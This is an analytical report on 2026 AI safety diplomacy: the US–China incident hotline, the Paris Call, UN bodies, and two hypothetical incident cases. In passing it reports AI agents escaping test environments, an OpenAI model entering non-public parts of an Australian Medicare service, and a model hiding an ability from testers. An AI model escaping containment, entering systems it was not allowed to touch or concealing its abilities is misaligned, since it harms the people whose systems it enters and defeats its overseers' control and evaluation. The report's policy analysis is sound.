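On 21 September, two days before the meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the US and China had already agreed to open a hotline for AI safety incidents, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen about two months later. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) adds that the wider dialogue was meant to reach a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the same day that the two sides had discussed AI alongside trade. The agreement came before the French meeting, so the meeting did not cause it, although the summer's accidents probably contributed to both.

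Donald Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit, which began on the day the Council met. Each government then published its own version. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, which are nearly identical and establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. But the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in November 2026".

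The name seems unlikely to let anyone argue later that a particular model falls outside the agreement because it is not superintelligent, since the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. A bigger problem is that neither government published much else. In *China and the US agree*, an Associated Press report, Wu (2026) called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". Separately, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

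### Who would tell whom?

Bessent said the U.S. and Chinese governments should each be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. DeepSeek would have no direct channel to Washington, so if one of its agents escaped from a test in Hangzhou, the company would presumably tell Chinese officials, who would decide whether to tell the Americans. The alerts would cover DeepSeek's models only because they are Chinese, and neither government's published text imposes any duty on companies.

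The channel therefore depends on what each government learns at home. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule was written for incidents such as data breaches and network failures, so it might not cover a model that hid an ability from its testers. An American warning could also arrive late if the federal government had to wait for California to pass on a report.

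Public statements do not explain who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, EconoTimes found. One Chinese account suggests that the negotiators had simply run out of time. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, quotes someone involved on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very tight and that specifics would come in November. It lists what they still had to decide:

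- which incidents each side must report, and how quickly;
- what information they would share;
- what would happen if one side failed to report.

The last item, a penalty, is the most demanding because it would turn a courtesy into an obligation. The accounts of Bessent's remarks mention nothing similar. The commentary also argues that without notifications there would be no collection of past cases from which to learn how the risks develop. This is a good reason to report minor incidents as well as disasters, as airlines do with near misses.

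Choosing a threshold for alerts is difficult. July's intrusion at Hugging Face might not have met one based on harm, since the known damage was modest. A threshold based on behaviour, such as an agent leaving its test environment, would cover that case and the Anthropic ones. But a rival government would then learn something from each alert about what an unreleased American or Chinese model can do, so officials would be tempted to interpret the rule narrowly.

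In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche used the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model, EconoTimes reported. He warned that without shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both knew what a nuclear weapon was and who owned it. Such a promise is harder to apply to AI because an intrusion by an AI agent can look like ordinary hacking for weeks.

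A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hinder even those.

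### What happened in Shenzhen?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would be a bigger step than an alert channel, because testing can prevent accidents that an alert would only report. It would also be more relevant to DeepSeek, whose December policy is about such tests.

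Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". That leaves open what counts as major. A missile strike presumably does, but it is less clear whether a cyberattack or jamming a satellite does.

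The agreement is closer to what Pakistan's Ishaq Dar asked the Council for in September than to anything the chief executives proposed. It does not cover accidents in company laboratories, and the Reuters story does not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but it is weak evidence because it is a news aggregator's summary and gives no terms.

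Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved.

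It is unclear whether the AI dialogue took place in November. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. A week later a photo caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as set for that month. The caption accompanied Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which argued that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without publicity. If neither happened, the next obvious opportunity was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expected to meet again.

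### The Paris Call

Groups of countries had also begun to act before the Council met. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign, although it was about to chair a Council meeting on much the same subject.

France organised its own declaration seven weeks later. President Emmanuel Macron invited researchers and companies to the Élysée Palace on 9 November, as part of a programme called Global Tech Thinkers, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists the signatories:

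| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Other organisations | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

No Chinese company is on the list, and neither are the American and Chinese governments, Google or Meta. The declaration remains open to new signatories. It is unclear from the list whether France invited DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. Mistral signed and, like DeepSeek, publishes open weights, so that practice was evidently no obstacle to signing.

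The Paris Call is the most likely of that autumn's developments to have grown out of the Council meeting. All three companies that briefed the Council signed it, as did LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Ten days earlier, Barrot's essay had presented the meeting as the first stage of an international effort. But the Council did not ask for a declaration, and French officials may simply have gone back to people they already knew.

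The companies promised outside testing "where appropriate", ways to shut systems down, and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the text too weak. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The criticism is fair, because a company that decides for itself when a test is appropriate can skip the one most likely to delay a product, and an alert with no deadline can arrive after the incident is already public.

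The opening of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) suggests why the promises are soft. It presents AI as an unprecedented source of economic and social progress and gives its aim as laying foundations for "safe adoption". Governments and companies that want AI sales to grow could all agree to that. Bengio had asked the Council for licences, but Microsoft and OpenAI probably wouldn't sign a text that required them.

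The declaration could still be useful because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents escaped during tests, both signed it. If either company has another escape and tells nobody, journalists and the other signatories can point to the promise. That sanction is weak but easy to use. The Seoul commitments of 2024 relied on the same sort of pressure, and not every signatory met its deadline.

Britain was not among the signatories, but it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover far more of frontier AI development than the Paris Call does. But it would be much harder to reach, since the group normally works by consensus and the American government opposed international controls in September.

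### The Council and the wider UN

The Council discussed technology again on 24 November, considering whether efforts to resolve conflicts could keep up with AI and drones. António Guterres told members that "killer robots must have no place in our future", Global Issues reported. This meeting was mainly about how armies and armed groups use technology, whereas France's earlier meeting had been about what happens when a company loses control of its own technology. No evidence connects the two meetings beyond the Council's growing interest in the area.

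On 18 November, eight weeks after the French meeting, a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security held its opening session. This goes some way towards the working group that Yi Zeng suggested to the Council in 2023. Members have used informal expert groups before, for instance on climate and security. Such groups cannot adopt decisions or bind anyone, but regular meetings could help diplomats learn about subjects such as model evaluations before they have to debate them in public. It is unclear who proposed the group or whether the September meeting had anything to do with it.

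About 100 countries tried to begin negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but failed in Geneva in the week before the November meeting. The Geneva talks operate by consensus, the same rule Russia had wanted in September for talks on AI.

Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. As secretary-general he cannot impose that deadline, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it in the remaining eleven months. Countries might agree on a short statement of principles in that time, but a framework with inspectors would need the consent of the United States, which ruled out global governance in September.

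The most natural place to prepare such a framework is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every UN member. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with the Scientific Panel. Under the founding resolution, the first Dialogue was to be in Geneva in July 2026 and the second in New York in 2027, so the second falls within Guterres's year. The 40-member Panel presents a yearly report to the Dialogue, as well as shorter briefs like its September brief on AI agents. Both bodies were planned long before the French meeting, and both deal only with non-military AI.

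The Panel can collect and explain evidence, but the resolution does not let it tell governments what to do. It could still help incident reporting by proposing a definition of an AI incident. Bengio had asked the Council for one, and the US–China texts lack one. He co-chairs the Panel, which makes such a proposal more likely. Governments might also find it easier to adopt a definition from scientists than from a rival.

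### Two test cases for incident reporting

The easiest way to judge how far the September proposals got is to imagine two new incidents. In the first, an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese government server. In the second, a stranger runs a copy of a DeepSeek model on a rented computer and uses it to break into a French hospital.

| Arrangement | American agent in a Chinese server | Copy of a DeepSeek model in a French hospital |
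|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Washington could warn Beijing, if it knew and judged the incident serious | Probably no alert, because France is outside the arrangement |
| Paris Call | The company has promised an alert if it is a signatory | DeepSeek has made no promise; a signatory could pass on a warning |
| Council expert group | Members could discuss it | Members could discuss it |
| Scientific Panel | It could analyse the case later, if someone released the records | The same, though the records might be with the attacker |

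The hotline seems designed for the first case, which is also the most likely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding. A prompt call from Washington might prevent retaliation, but the company would first have to notice the escape, which can take time. The Australian case became public only about three months after it happened. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that its model had entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, with no evidence that it reached individual patients' records. The new channel would not have helped Australia, which is not part of the US–China arrangement.

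Existing rules would help more in the second case than any of the new ones. Under European Union law, hospitals are already expected to give national authorities an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours. But the hospital might not know that an AI agent had carried out the attack, let alone which model the agent used. DeepSeek and the Chinese government might never find out. A reporting system for open-weight models would therefore have to start with reports from victims and the companies that rent out computers, then bring in the developer to help explain what the model did.

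DeepSeek could contribute without waiting for any of these arrangements. Its release policy of 3 December was a substantial safety statement. The policy may have been influenced more by the national framework that China published in September than by the Council, since China asks companies in that framework to manage risks at every stage. But as Chinese technology outlets described it, the policy mainly covers what DeepSeek checks before publishing a model. The company could also name a contact for people who find its models involved in an attack, and publish what it learns from those cases, as Hugging Face did in July. The main difficulty would probably be China's export rules.
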